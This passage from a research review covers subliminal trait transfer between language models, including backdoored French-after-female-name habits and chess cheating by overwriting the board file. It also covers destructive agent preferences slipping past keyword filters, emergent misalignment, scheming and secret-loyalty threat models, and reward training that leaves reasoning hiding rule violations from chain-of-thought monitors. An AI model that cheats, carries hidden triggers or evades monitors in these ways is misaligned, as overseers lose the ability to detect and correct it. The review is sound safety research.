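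In a cruder test on the digit network, Chauhan (2025) averaged the auxiliary logits of matching and mismatched teachers and trained a student on the result. The blog post, *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, reports accuracy of 56.2% with one teacher, 24.6% after adding a second from a different random start, and 14.7% with five.

Chauhan attributes the drop to destructive interference between incompatible internal coordinate systems. Simple arithmetic explains much of it. If $h_0$ is the student's initial auxiliary output and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the two teachers, the error that the student corrects is

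$$\tfrac12(h_1-h_0)+\tfrac12(h_2-h_0).$$

The first half contains the matching teacher's movement at half its usual strength. The second half is mostly the difference between two unrelated networks, which pulls the student in a different direction. Teachers from different seeds also have different heads, so the experiment can't show whether the hidden layers or the heads cause the damage.

Chauhan also reports a correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and how similar the student's representations were to the teachers'. That figure comes from only three conditions, so it adds little evidence.

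### Good teachers and good students

Transfer between two different models is often much stronger in one direction than in the other. Tang and colleagues compared the original Pythia-160M with two new versions pretrained under nominally the same settings. One of the new versions, Modern1234, passed a preference for dogs strongly to the other two models but picked up little from either. The original picked up a lot from both and passed on little. Among the OLMo models, the one pretrained on the C4 dataset had the weakest same-model transfer but was a comparatively strong teacher of the others.

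A model can therefore be good at passing on a preference and bad at acquiring one. To study the two abilities separately, the researchers took 13 checkpoints from the last half of Pythia-160M's pretraining and trained students from each checkpoint on numbers from teachers at every checkpoint. They did the same for nine variants of the model, and for three other animals in the original. A simple formula described the resulting grids:

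$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}.$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the transfer from teacher checkpoint $t$ to student checkpoint $s$, $a_t$ is the teacher's ability to pass on the preference, and $b_s$ is the student's ability to acquire it. The last term raises the predicted transfer for checkpoints that are close together in pretraining. When the researchers hid some cells of a grid and used the formula to predict them from the rest, it explained 90–97% of the variation. It did about as well in three of four OLMo models and clearly worse in the fourth.

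Suppose model A has a teaching ability of 0.8 and a learning ability of 0.2, while B has 0.4 and 0.6. Ignoring the bonus, A passes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to its own copy and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to B, but B passes only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to A. Someone who tested A's data only on A's own copy would underestimate its possible effect on B by a factor of three.

Given the same number lists, students built on the other two models ended with a stronger preference than Modern1234's own copies. This took at least ten passes over the data and was rare. In 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons, the teacher's own copies stayed ahead at every point measured. Same-model transfer often peaks early and then declines, while transfer between different Pythia models keeps rising, so the measured gap depends on when training stops.

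The abilities to teach a trait and to learn one both develop during pretraining. In the Pythia-160M models, transfer between copies of the same checkpoint was weak for most of pretraining and then rose sharply, at different times in different models. The early teachers already named their animal almost every time, so a weak preference in the teacher can't explain the delay. At step 85,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M was a better teacher than student. Later checkpoints trained on its numbers acquired a stronger preference than another copy of the same checkpoint did.

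When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, the abilities to teach and to learn a trait appeared much sooner, and the ability to teach again came first. A checkpoint from step 2,000 could pass on a preference for bears to later checkpoints, but a student from step 2,000 learned almost nothing from later teachers with stronger preferences. The ability to learn appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

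A single failed test between two models is hard to interpret. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 may have failed to affect Qwen because the models are too different, because GPT-4.1 is a poor teacher, or because Qwen is a poor student.

### Transfer through ordinary text

Preferences transfer between model families much more easily through prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) introduced a method of the same name, which trains students on a teacher's filtered answers to ordinary instructions, and found that it also works on students from other families. After training on answers from a Gemma 3 teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan, a Llama 3.1 8B student named Reagan in 74% of answers to questions about its favourites and a Qwen3 14B student in 96%, while control students never named him. For Catholicism, the figures were 40% for the Llama student and 12% for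 the Qwen student.

This transfer between model families may not count as subliminal, because the prose still contains readable traces of the preference. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. Arthur Conmy and a group led by Helena Casademunt both attribute the transfer to such traces.

Some of the data plainly showed the teacher's trait. When asked what people forget when they plan a party, a teacher that favoured the United Kingdom listed "bin liners", which an American would call "trash bags". The original filters missed this answer, and only a later judge, told exactly what to look for, removed it. Students also picked up more of the trait from answers to open-ended requests, which leave room for tone and subject matter to vary, than from answers to narrower ones.

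Feng and colleagues tested the reply on the Catholicism data. They listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found at least one of them in about 1 in 200 answers. They then had a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge a sample of the answers with the original instructions. Gemini rejected about half of the answers that contained a listed word and 2% of the rest. When they generated new data and used Gemini as the filter, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often as before, and the reduction was larger at rank 256.

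Filtering with a better reader therefore removed about half of the effect, though the size of the reduction is uncertain because there was only one seed. The rest could come from traces of meaning that Gemini also missed or from a signal with no meaning. Either way, passing a filter is weak evidence that a text carries no meaning, because the result depended on which model did the filtering.

A skill is less likely than a religion to show in a teacher's prose. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions and removed anything about counting or spelling. Students built on the same Qwen model became much better at counting letters. A student built on Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from Nvidia, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on counting directly, so it was able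 to learn the task.

Prose evidently does not transfer every trait to every model. The contrast with Reagan and Catholicism is what we would expect if the leakage reply is right, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and Nemotron may be poor at learning from indirect signals. Training a Nemotron student on answers from a letter-counting Nemotron teacher would test this.

### Telling leaked meaning from an accidental signal

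If a signal depends on incidental features of one model, copies of that model should learn far more from it than other models do. That advantage should shrink or vanish if the signal carries meaning that other models can read. The soft-label experiments of Tang and colleagues show the second pattern. When the teacher's probabilities for animal names were part of the loss, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

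Comparing one student with another isn't enough, because models differ in how well they learn. A fairer test would use two models, A and B, in all four combinations:

$$R=\frac{M_{AA}\,M_{BB}}{M_{AB}\,M_{BA}}.$$

Here $M_{AB}$ is the transfer from a teacher built on A to a student built on B. If transfer depended only on teaching and learning ability, those abilities would cancel and $R$ would be 1, as it is for the two imaginary models above, where (0.16 × 0.24) / (0.48 × 0.08) = 1. A ratio well above 1 would mean that transfer is stronger between matching models. The measure works only if none of the four transfer values is close to zero or to its maximum.

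A ratio near 1 would show that both models respond to the signal in the same way, but not necessarily that the signal has meaning. Rewording the data with a third model would help test for meaning, because it keeps what an answer says while changing the teacher's choice of words. Draganov and colleagues found that the preferences they studied could survive such rewording, which is more evidence for leaked meaning. Number lists can't be reworded, so the weak transfer from Pythia to OLMo has to be checked another way, by seeing whether dog-loving teachers in both families favour the same numbers. If they do, the models probably learned a shared association from similar pretraining text.

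One experiment could combine the two tests for prose. Qwen and Llama teachers would be trained either to favour Catholicism or to count letters, and all would answer the same instructions. Qwen and Llama students would then train on these answers, some on the originals and others on reworded versions. If the leakage reply is right, the preference for Catholicism should cross between the models and survive rewording, while letter counting should do neither. If that preference also passed much more strongly between matching models, and rewording removed that advantage, the answers would be carrying both kinds of signal.

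## Which traits and abilities can pass

Any language model can already talk about Catholicism, and a one-line system prompt is enough to make it favour that religion. Like this preference, most traits in the literature require no new knowledge to express, so training on a teacher's numbers might only strengthen a tendency the student had from the start. Blank and colleagues' tests of random steering vectors also suggest this, since students learned the vectors but gained no recognisable trait from them.

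Letter counting is a harder case because no instruction makes a model good at it. It is one of four tests that Dubiński and colleagues reported in October 2026. In all four, the teacher and student were built on the same Qwen model.

| What the teacher had learned | Teacher | Student | Comparison | Student trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To predict a random network (R²) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 (linear formula) | Probabilities |
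| To count letters | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (before training) | Written answers |
| To answer in French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (male names) | Probabilities |
| To cheat at chess | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% (before training) | Probabilities |

### Installing a new ability

For the first test, the researchers drew the 420 weights of a small network at random and froze them. The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and returns four others. No text describes this function, so a language model can't have learned it in pretraining. Before training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave an answer in the right format for 3 of 3,000 test inputs. The teacher needed five passes over 50,000 examples to learn the function.

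The teacher then continued 250,000 short word lists and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers filtered out anything that contained a digit or a word from the task's own prompt. At each position, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely tokens. The researchers filtered those tokens too, because the probabilities could otherwise have carried readable hints, as they did for animal names in the experiments of Tang and colleagues.

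The score, $R^2$, compares a model's total squared error with the error from always giving the average correct output:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{average}}}.$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. The student scored 0.38. A model with no information about a random function could not score well above 0 on 3,000 inputs, so a control student is hardly needed to show that new information about the function passed to the student.

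It is less clear how much passed. The best linear formula, fitted directly to the task's examples, scored 0.27, below the student's score, which suggests that the student learned part of what makes the function nonlinear. But this was the strongest result from three random networks. The other two students scored 0.25 and 0.21, slightly below their linear formulas. All three students beat the formula on one of the four outputs, which a linear formula predicts poorly. The results support only the conclusion that a student can acquire a rough version of a function it was never trained on.

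The student also needed the teacher's probabilities to learn the function. When it trained on the words the teacher wrote instead, it scored 0.00. It still gave every answer as four whole numbers, so it had learned the task's format from the text.

Training on written text was enough to transfer letter counting, which the model could already do, but badly. The teacher learned from 39,600 labelled examples to count one letter in a list of 11 to 13 words, then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. The student's accuracy reached 59.8% when both models had LoRA adapters only on the attention weights, a non-standard setup.

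Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal transfer may amplify abilities a model already has, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to establish this. One could test it by teaching a model a little of the random function directly, then checking whether the teacher's written words improve its score.

System prompts produced much weaker results in both cases. The best one raised letter-counting accuracy to 29.8%. For the random network, even a prompt with 128 solved examples left the model slightly less accurate than if it had always answered with the average.

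### What a single vector can reproduce

If a single steering vector carries every trait, some vector should give the untrained model the same abilities as the students. Dubiński and colleagues searched for one by training a vector directly on labelled examples of each task. They added the vector at one layer, on the last token of the prompt.

On the random network's ordinary test inputs, the best vector scored 0.39, about the same as the student. When the researchers added 0.5 to every input number and recomputed the correct outputs, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. When they wrote the original inputs as English words, the vector scored −0.13 and the student 0.16.

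Adding a constant vector can make a model's answers depend on the input by switching on a computation, but only one that the frozen layers can already perform. For example, suppose a later layer has a unit that outputs max(0, $a$ − 100), where $a$ is the first input number and never exceeds 50. The unit always outputs 0. If the constant vector adds 150 to what the unit receives, its output becomes $a$ + 50, so the model's answer can now depend on $a$.

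This suggests why the vector fails on new inputs. Training found a constant that makes the existing layers give roughly the right answers for whole numbers written as digits. Decimals and number words produce different activations, so the same constant has a different effect. The student's adapters changed the attention weights, so they could also change how the model processes the numbers. The student and the teacher each kept about three quarters of their score on the shifted inputs (the teacher's fell from 0.92 to 0.70). The student seems to have learned some of the teacher's way of solving the task along with its answers.

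Letter counting gave a similar result. The best vector reached 48.8% accuracy, between the scores of the two kinds of student. On texts where the letter occurred 11 to 15 times, more often than in any training example, the vector scored 0% and the better student scored 11.1%.

The single-direction view was based on preferences, where it still has good support. It now looks too narrow to explain subliminal transfer in general, which agrees with the result from the digit network, where training only the biases failed. The comparison isn't decisive, because the researchers fitted the vector to the task instead of extracting it from the student, and they tried only one layer and one token at a time. A more direct test would be to measure the student's average shift in activations, remove it, and see whether the ability disappears.

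### Conditional habits and cheating

For the third test, Dubiński and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a backdoor like the one Feng and colleagues had used, so that it answered in French after a female name and in English otherwise. They then had this teacher model write number lists and kept about 90,000 that it was much more likely to write than the untuned model was.

The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had not seen in training, so the students had learned something about female names in general. The model already knew French and could recognise female names, so the training passed on only the link between the two.

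Transfer was uneven, with rates of 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% in three repetitions. When rank-8 adapters covered the feed-forward weights as well as the attention weights, the rate never exceeded 1%, while rank-1 adapters on the same weights gave 3.5%. A rank-1 student trained on written numbers instead of probabilities also acquired the habit, but it needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate fell from 17.0% to 8.5% by the end of training.

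That last student's teacher was the untuned model with one steering vector added. A constant vector can produce a conditional habit because later layers can respond to the same addition differently depending on the name in the prompt. The backdoor therefore does not count against the single-direction view the way the random network does.

The chess experiment also began with a steering vector. In the benchmark, a model plays against a chess engine and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers tried random changes to a vector in Qwen3.6-27B and repeatedly moved it towards the changes that led to more cheating. The steered model won 90.6% of its games. It then wrote 100,000 number lists.

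Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The untrained model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games, and students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers does not by itself make a model cheat. Each student played only 64 games, so its rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but all three students reached at least 50%. Since the untrained model already cheated sometimes, the training strengthened an existing tendency.

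*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a similar result with a more ordinary habit, a preference for destructive actions such as deleting a file instead of archiving it. Students acquired the teacher's preference from records of safe tasks, even after keyword filters had removed explicit signs of it. However, records of an agent's actions can contain more readable traces of a preference than numbers can, and keyword filters are poor at catching them.

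Steered teachers can also pass on whole statements. Morgulis and Hewitt trained steering vectors for eight false or harmful claims, including "AI is superior to humans". Prompted teachers failed to pass these on. Students of steered teachers gave the claims a consistently higher probability, but it was still low, so the claims would seldom appear in ordinary answers.

### From numbers to pictures

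Training on numbers can also change how a model handles images, as Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026). They used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads both text and images. Its vision encoder turns an image into tokens, which the transformer layers process in the same way as words. Each student trained on 100,000 number lists, which changed the shared transformer layers but not the vision encoder.

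The researchers showed each student 160 unrelated pictures, such as clouds and landscapes, and measured how far its activations had moved towards those for pictures of its teacher's trait. The activations had moved in that direction in 53 of 56 students. For animals and colours, the average movement was 5.4% of the distance between activations for pictures of other things and those for pictures of the trait. Students of a teacher without a trait showed almost no movement. Activations also moved towards the teacher's trait in all 18 students built on a different model, Molmo2.

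Qwen3-VL also serves as the text encoder of Qwen-Image, which generates pictures from descriptions. Amjith and colleagues replaced this encoder with a student and left the rest of Qwen-Image unchanged. With the description "My favorite animal.", the cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 5.7 percentage points, and the lion students raised the share of lion pictures by 4.7. Neither raised the share of the other animal. These effects are small, and several of the confidence intervals barely exclude zero. In a separate comparison, the rise was 21.4 points for two fully fine-tuned cat students and 9.9 for the LoRA students, so the effect does not depend on LoRA.

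Colours and art styles rose by less than one point, and patterns did not rise at all. The colour students' image activations had shifted about as far as the animal students', so a shift inside the model does not guarantee a visible effect.

To find the cause of the shift, the researchers averaged each student's change in activations over ordinary text tokens and added this constant vector to every token in the untrained model. The vector moved the image activations 211% as far as the student's own training had, and raised the share of cat pictures by 7.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the students. It overshoots partly because text tokens had changed more than image tokens. It also describes only part of the change, since its cosine with the student's change at image tokens was 0.35 across the whole residual stream. The agreement is closer along the directions that distinguish pictures of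 one trait from pictures of another.

A constant vector may also explain why animals appear in the pictures and colours don't. The researchers took the change in activations between "A dress." and "A crimson dress." and added it to the activations for "A dress." Concentrating the change on the word "dress" produced a crimson dress, but spreading it over every token produced little of the colour. Art styles also depended on a single word, "picture", whereas a change spread over the whole description could replace one animal with another.

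But position can't be the only obstacle, because the colour still did not appear when the researchers placed a colour student's own vector on the noun at eight times its normal size. At its normal size, the vector moves the description only about 3% as far as naming the colour would, so even eight times that may be too little.

### Why a teacher that hates cats produces students that name them

A student that names the cat as its favourite animal may have acquired a preference for cats, or it may just be more likely to mention cats, whether or not it prefers them. Most studies can't distinguish these explanations because they only use teachers that love the animal, so Amjith and colleagues added teachers that hate it.

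Students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat in 39% of their answers when asked which animal they loved, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. Students of either teacher also made Qwen-Image draw more cats, although the effect was weaker with the cat-hating teacher. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat, while the third did so in 60% of its answers.

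The similarity between the teachers' prompts may explain this. Both say that the model thinks about cats all the time, and they differ only in a few words about how it feels about them. Much of the shift they cause in the activations is therefore probably the same, and a student that learns this shared part becomes more likely to name a cat when a question asks for an animal. The answer would then express love for cats because the question asks for something the student loves.

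For some traits, students' answers reflect whether the teacher loved or hated something. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%. The feeling evidently reaches the cat students' weights too, since a method that reads words from weight changes picked out "disgusting" for every student of a teacher that hated cats. But it often has little influence on the answers. These students all trained on written numbers, and training on the teacher's probabilities instead might pass on more of the feeling.

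Preference studies need two control students, one trained on the outputs of a neutral teacher and one on those of a teacher prompted to hate the same thing. The first shows that the teacher's prompt mattered, but the second is needed to show that the preference did.

### Traits that move together

A teacher's prompt also affects traits that it never names. In 56% of the cases Zhao and Zhong examined, an answer from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as another shade of red or another city in the same region, gained more log-probability than the trait. Related answers rose in probability together whether the teacher wrote numbers, computer code or solutions to arithmetic problems.

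A student can shift more toward related words than toward the one its teacher prefers. When a teacher preferred vermilion, its student's log-probability rose by 10.89 for "red" and 6.21 for "scarlet" by the end of training, but by only 0.16 for "vermilion". A researcher who counted only "vermilion" answers would have concluded that nothing transferred.

An answer can gain a lot and still not become the favourite, because it may have started from a very low probability. Among the 30 colours tested, this student gave scarlet 83% of the probability and red 17%, although red had gained more.

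The spread to related traits develops in stages. Before training, the model nearly always favoured blue. After 43 of 471 training steps, the probability of blue had fallen for 29 of the 30 students, whatever colour their teachers loved, and the probabilities of most other colours had risen. Differences between the students grew later. An early rise in the probability of "red" is therefore weak evidence that a student's teacher loved red. Comparing the student with students whose teachers loved other colours gives better evidence than comparing it with the untrained model.

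Related traits may change together because their directions in the activations overlap, as with emerald and green. If so, a teacher told to love two colours should pass them on more evenly when their directions are similar. Zhao and Zhong trained students from 50 pairs of colours whose prompts shifted the activations in similar directions and 50 pairs whose prompts shifted them in opposing directions, relative to the average colour. In 58% of the opposing pairs, the student liked one colour more than a control student did and the other less, compared with 22% of the similar pairs. Measures based on entangled numbers predicted little of this pattern.

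### Harmful behaviour, simple and complex

Broadly harmful behaviour passes easily. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to give harmful responses to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. The models then gave harmful responses to other kinds of request too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The team used these models as teachers, had them answer harmless prompts, and filtered out any harmful answers.

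With Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students trained on the teachers' answers reached 57.6%. Other students wrote their own answers and learned only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each token, and they reached 67.2%.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the student even less information. The student writes lists, and a judge model with a trait returns only a score for each. The student still acquires the trait, but not when the researchers remove the difference in scores between judges. The score is the judge's log-probability for the list, so this method is closely related to the one in which a teacher rates the student's tokens.

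The training prompts strongly affected how much passed to the student. On mathematics problems, Askin and colleagues' student models reached only 25–32%, despite having six times as many examples. The teacher mainly determined which requests drew harmful answers. When one harmful model supplied the text and another supplied the probabilities, the student's pattern of harm followed the second model's.

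Researchers have not yet tested whether more complex forms of misalignment can pass. Dubiński and colleagues are concerned about three. A reward seeker behaves well in ordinary use but cheats on tests that it can exploit. A scheming model behaves well to serve a later goal. A model with a secret loyalty promotes a particular person or government when it can do so subtly. Each would combine a goal, a condition for acting on it, and the skill to recognise when that condition holds.

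Existing experiments have tested these ingredients one at a time. A cheating tendency, a conditional habit and a rough new skill have each passed to a student, always in a weaker form than in the teacher and usually when the student trained on the teacher's output probabilities. This doesn't show that they would pass together. A student might inherit the goal without the restraint that hides it, which would make the problem easier to notice. It might also inherit the whole pattern, since a fine-tuned teacher stores all of it in the same weights.

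Dubiński and colleagues chose simpler stand-ins because the complex forms are hard to produce and measure reliably. A manageable next step would be to fine-tune a teacher to cheat at chess only when the prompt says that nobody will review the game. Its students could play with and without that sentence in the prompt, and the difference in cheating rates would show whether they had acquired the condition as well as the cheating.

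## Side effects of training a single model on one task

The one-step theorem assumes that the student imitates a teacher, as every student so far has. A model trained alone on one task has no teacher. Its other outputs still change because they depend on the same layers as the trained output, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that they improve or move in any particular direction.

### Help and harm through shared layers

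Researchers knew about these side effects long before anyone reported subliminal transfer, and at first they tried to encourage them. Rich Caruana argued in his 1997 paper *Multitask Learning* that a network often learns a task better if it also trains on related tasks, because errors on those tasks help shape the shared layers. One of his networks learned to predict both the risk to pneumonia patients and their lab results. Doctors would not yet have the lab results when they needed the risk prediction, so the network couldn't use them as inputs, but it could learn from them as outputs during training.

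Researchers applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A game's score may change too rarely to train the early layers well, so they gave game-playing agents auxiliary tasks such as predicting the next reward. Many agents also have two heads on shared layers, a policy head that chooses actions and a value head that estimates future reward. Because the layers are shared, training the value head also changes the agent's actions.

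Whether the change helps depends on what the other head is for. In the toy network with one shared weight, a training step for the first head moved the second head's output from 3 to 4.2. If the right answer for the second head is 5, its loss falls from 2 to 0.32. If the right answer is 1, its loss rises from 2 to 5.12. In general, a small step of size $\eta$ on task $A$ changes the loss on task $B$ by about

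$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

When the toy network is trained without a teacher, the first task's gradient on the shared weight is −4. The second task's gradient is −6 when its answer is 5 and +6 when its answer is 1, so the product of the two gradients is positive in the first case and negative in the second. With a teacher, this product was a square, so it could not be negative.

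When a network trains on both tasks at once, a negative product means that the tasks pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that conflict isn't harmful in itself, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for the total loss. They attribute the harm to three conditions occurring together: the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, the step helps that gradient's task less and harms the other task more than the gradients alone would indicate. Some earlier methods avoided the problem by training separate networks and distilling them into one.

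Gradient surgery is a cheaper remedy. Whenever two gradients have a negative inner product, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{|g_j|^2}\,g_j.$$

If two losses have gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 1), the gradients sum to (9, 1), and a step against that sum lowers the first loss at a rate of 90 but raises the second at a rate of 8. Surgery changes the gradients to (5, 5) and (0, 1), which sum to (5, 6), so the first loss falls at a rate of 50 and the second at a rate of 1. Yu and colleagues report an absolute improvement of more than 30% over earlier approaches on a difficult set of robot-control tasks. The gradient-projection test in the digit network used the same subtraction for the opposite purpose, to remove the part that two gradients had in common.

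Later work made the remedy look less general. *Recon* (2023) found that such methods made conflicts only slightly less frequent during training, and sometimes more frequent. It instead finds the shared weights with the most conflict and gives each task its own copy of them. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts rarely occur when training large language models, where the gradients of different tasks are mostly aligned or nearly at right angles.

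An aligned gradient is desirable only if the developer wants the model to learn the second task. No developer would include "be malicious in general" among the tasks, so they would not compute its gradient.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also became misaligned in conversations unrelated to programming. Askin and colleagues later used this effect, called emergent misalignment, to create their harmful teachers. Aden-Ali and colleagues illustrate the training data with a login function that pastes whatever the user types into a database query, so an attacker could type a command instead of a name and the database would run it.

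Turner and colleagues extended the effect from code to bad advice on medicine, money and extreme sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used these three datasets to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model in the number experiments. They trained each copy with rank-32 LoRA for about one pass over 5,000 to 6,000 examples. They then asked 168 questions outside the training topic, eight times each, and had another model judge the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if the judge scored its alignment below 30 and its coherence at 70 or more. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

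*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect itself appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including single rank-1 adapters.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that narrow data can produce misalignment, but the results were very sensitive to minor features of the examples. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of a difference in response length. When the lengths were matched without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A control dataset therefore has to match the harmful one in form as well as topic.

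### A direction that several fine-tunes share

If training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice both make a model broadly harmful, they may be changing the same thing inside it. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in the activations of independently fine-tuned models, and showed that a direction from one model could be used to suppress misaligned behaviour in another. Haseeb and Tahir investigated which parts of the network produce the change.

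The researchers began with 50 questions, each paired with an aligned and a misaligned answer. For each fine-tuned model, they subtracted the average activations on the aligned answers from those on the misaligned ones to get a direction in the residual stream. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 of 20 to 17 of 20 for the medical model, and from 30 of 80 to 48 of 80 for the sports model.

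The researchers next looked for the attention heads that push the model in the misalignment direction. Attention heads are parallel parts of an attention layer, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. The researchers copied the contribution of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the original moved in the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries.

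Then they ran each fine-tuned model with its own top five replaced by their counterparts from the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on nine test questions. The last column gives the average over ten random replacements from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on bad advice about | No replacement | Top five replaced | Random five replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
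| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers did not become less coherent. The three shared attention heads were partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. Moving the heads' outputs from one model to another restored between 59% and 119% of their original effect on which of two prepared answers the model favoured.

This is good causal evidence for finance and sports, though it comes from only nine questions. The evidence for medicine is much weaker because the advantage over random replacement could be as small as two percentage points. All the prepared answers came from the medical model, and all three directions came from the same pairs, so the directions would resemble one another even if fine-tuning had done very little. The three models also started from the same weights, so attention heads that are well placed to change a model's tone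 might rank highest whatever the training data. The most useful comparison would be a model fine-tuned to be broadly cheerful or formal.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) provides evidence that the starting model matters too. Fine-tuned models are more misaligned on some test questions than others. The researchers could use a model's activations on the questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, even when those activations came from the pretrained model that preceded chat training. They also found moderate to high overlap between the directions in which fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. One would expect this if fine-tuning strengthened something the model could already do. Similarly, a preference for an animal tends to transfer when the model already has a vector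 that steers it towards that animal.

### When only the answer earns a reward

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have another model read this reasoning to catch cheating. Most try not to grade it, since penalizing reasoning that reveals a shortcut may remove the mention of the shortcut without stopping its use. But grading only the answer can still change the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen, one through the correlation between reasoning and answer and the other through the weights that produce both.

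The first route follows from how reinforcement learning usually works. The model writes several attempts at a problem $q$, and each attempt gets an advantage $A$, which is its reward minus the average for the group. The gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(z_t \mid z_{<t}, q)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a token and $z_t$ runs over every token of the attempt, reasoning included. The reward depends only on the answer, but it multiplies the gradient of every word that led up to it. The ungraded reasoning therefore receives a training signal, whereas the digit student's class head received none at all.

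Suppose a model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning in half of its attempts. Answers that follow a mention receive the reward 60% of the time, perhaps because they tend to show traces of the shortcut, and other answers receive it 90% of the time. If training reproduces each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, mentions fall from 50% to 40% of attempts after one round, even though the grader scores only the answers and not the reasoning (0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4).

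The second route, the shared-layer effect, would remain even if the developer left the reasoning tokens out of the gradient. The same layers and vocabulary head produce both the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes the word "cheat" less likely in answers can also make it less likely in reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning tokens would show how much of a given spillover depends on shared weights, and generating the reasoning with a separate copy of the weights would remove this route.

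The model has no teacher here, but it trains on its own outputs, filtered by the reward. This resembles Long and Paulo's experiment, where choosing which random numbers to train on was enough to create a preference for elephants. A reward can select for traits it doesn't measure if they happen to be more common in high-scoring attempts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

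A model's reasoning can also stop matching its answers. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rewarded models for answers that broke the stated task, for example by exceeding a word limit. The models learned to write answers that were far too long while still reasoning about how to stay within the limit. In coding tasks, some models' reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. A monitor that read the reasoning missed most of the violations. Removing the word limit from the prompt didn't reliably help, so the problem can occur even when the prompt doesn't openly contradict the reward.

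Neither route alone predicts this. The reward gave the model no reason to discuss the new aim, and the prompt gave it plenty of reason to discuss the limit. Still, because the answers now pursued the aim consistently, one might have expected shared weights to bring it into the reasoning too. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when it doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning.

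Training on answers can also make a model's reasoning more informative to a monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied training on problems with checkable answers and found that these gains depend strongly on the data. The gains coincided with closer attention to the prompt, but the answers did not depend more on the reasoning than before.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

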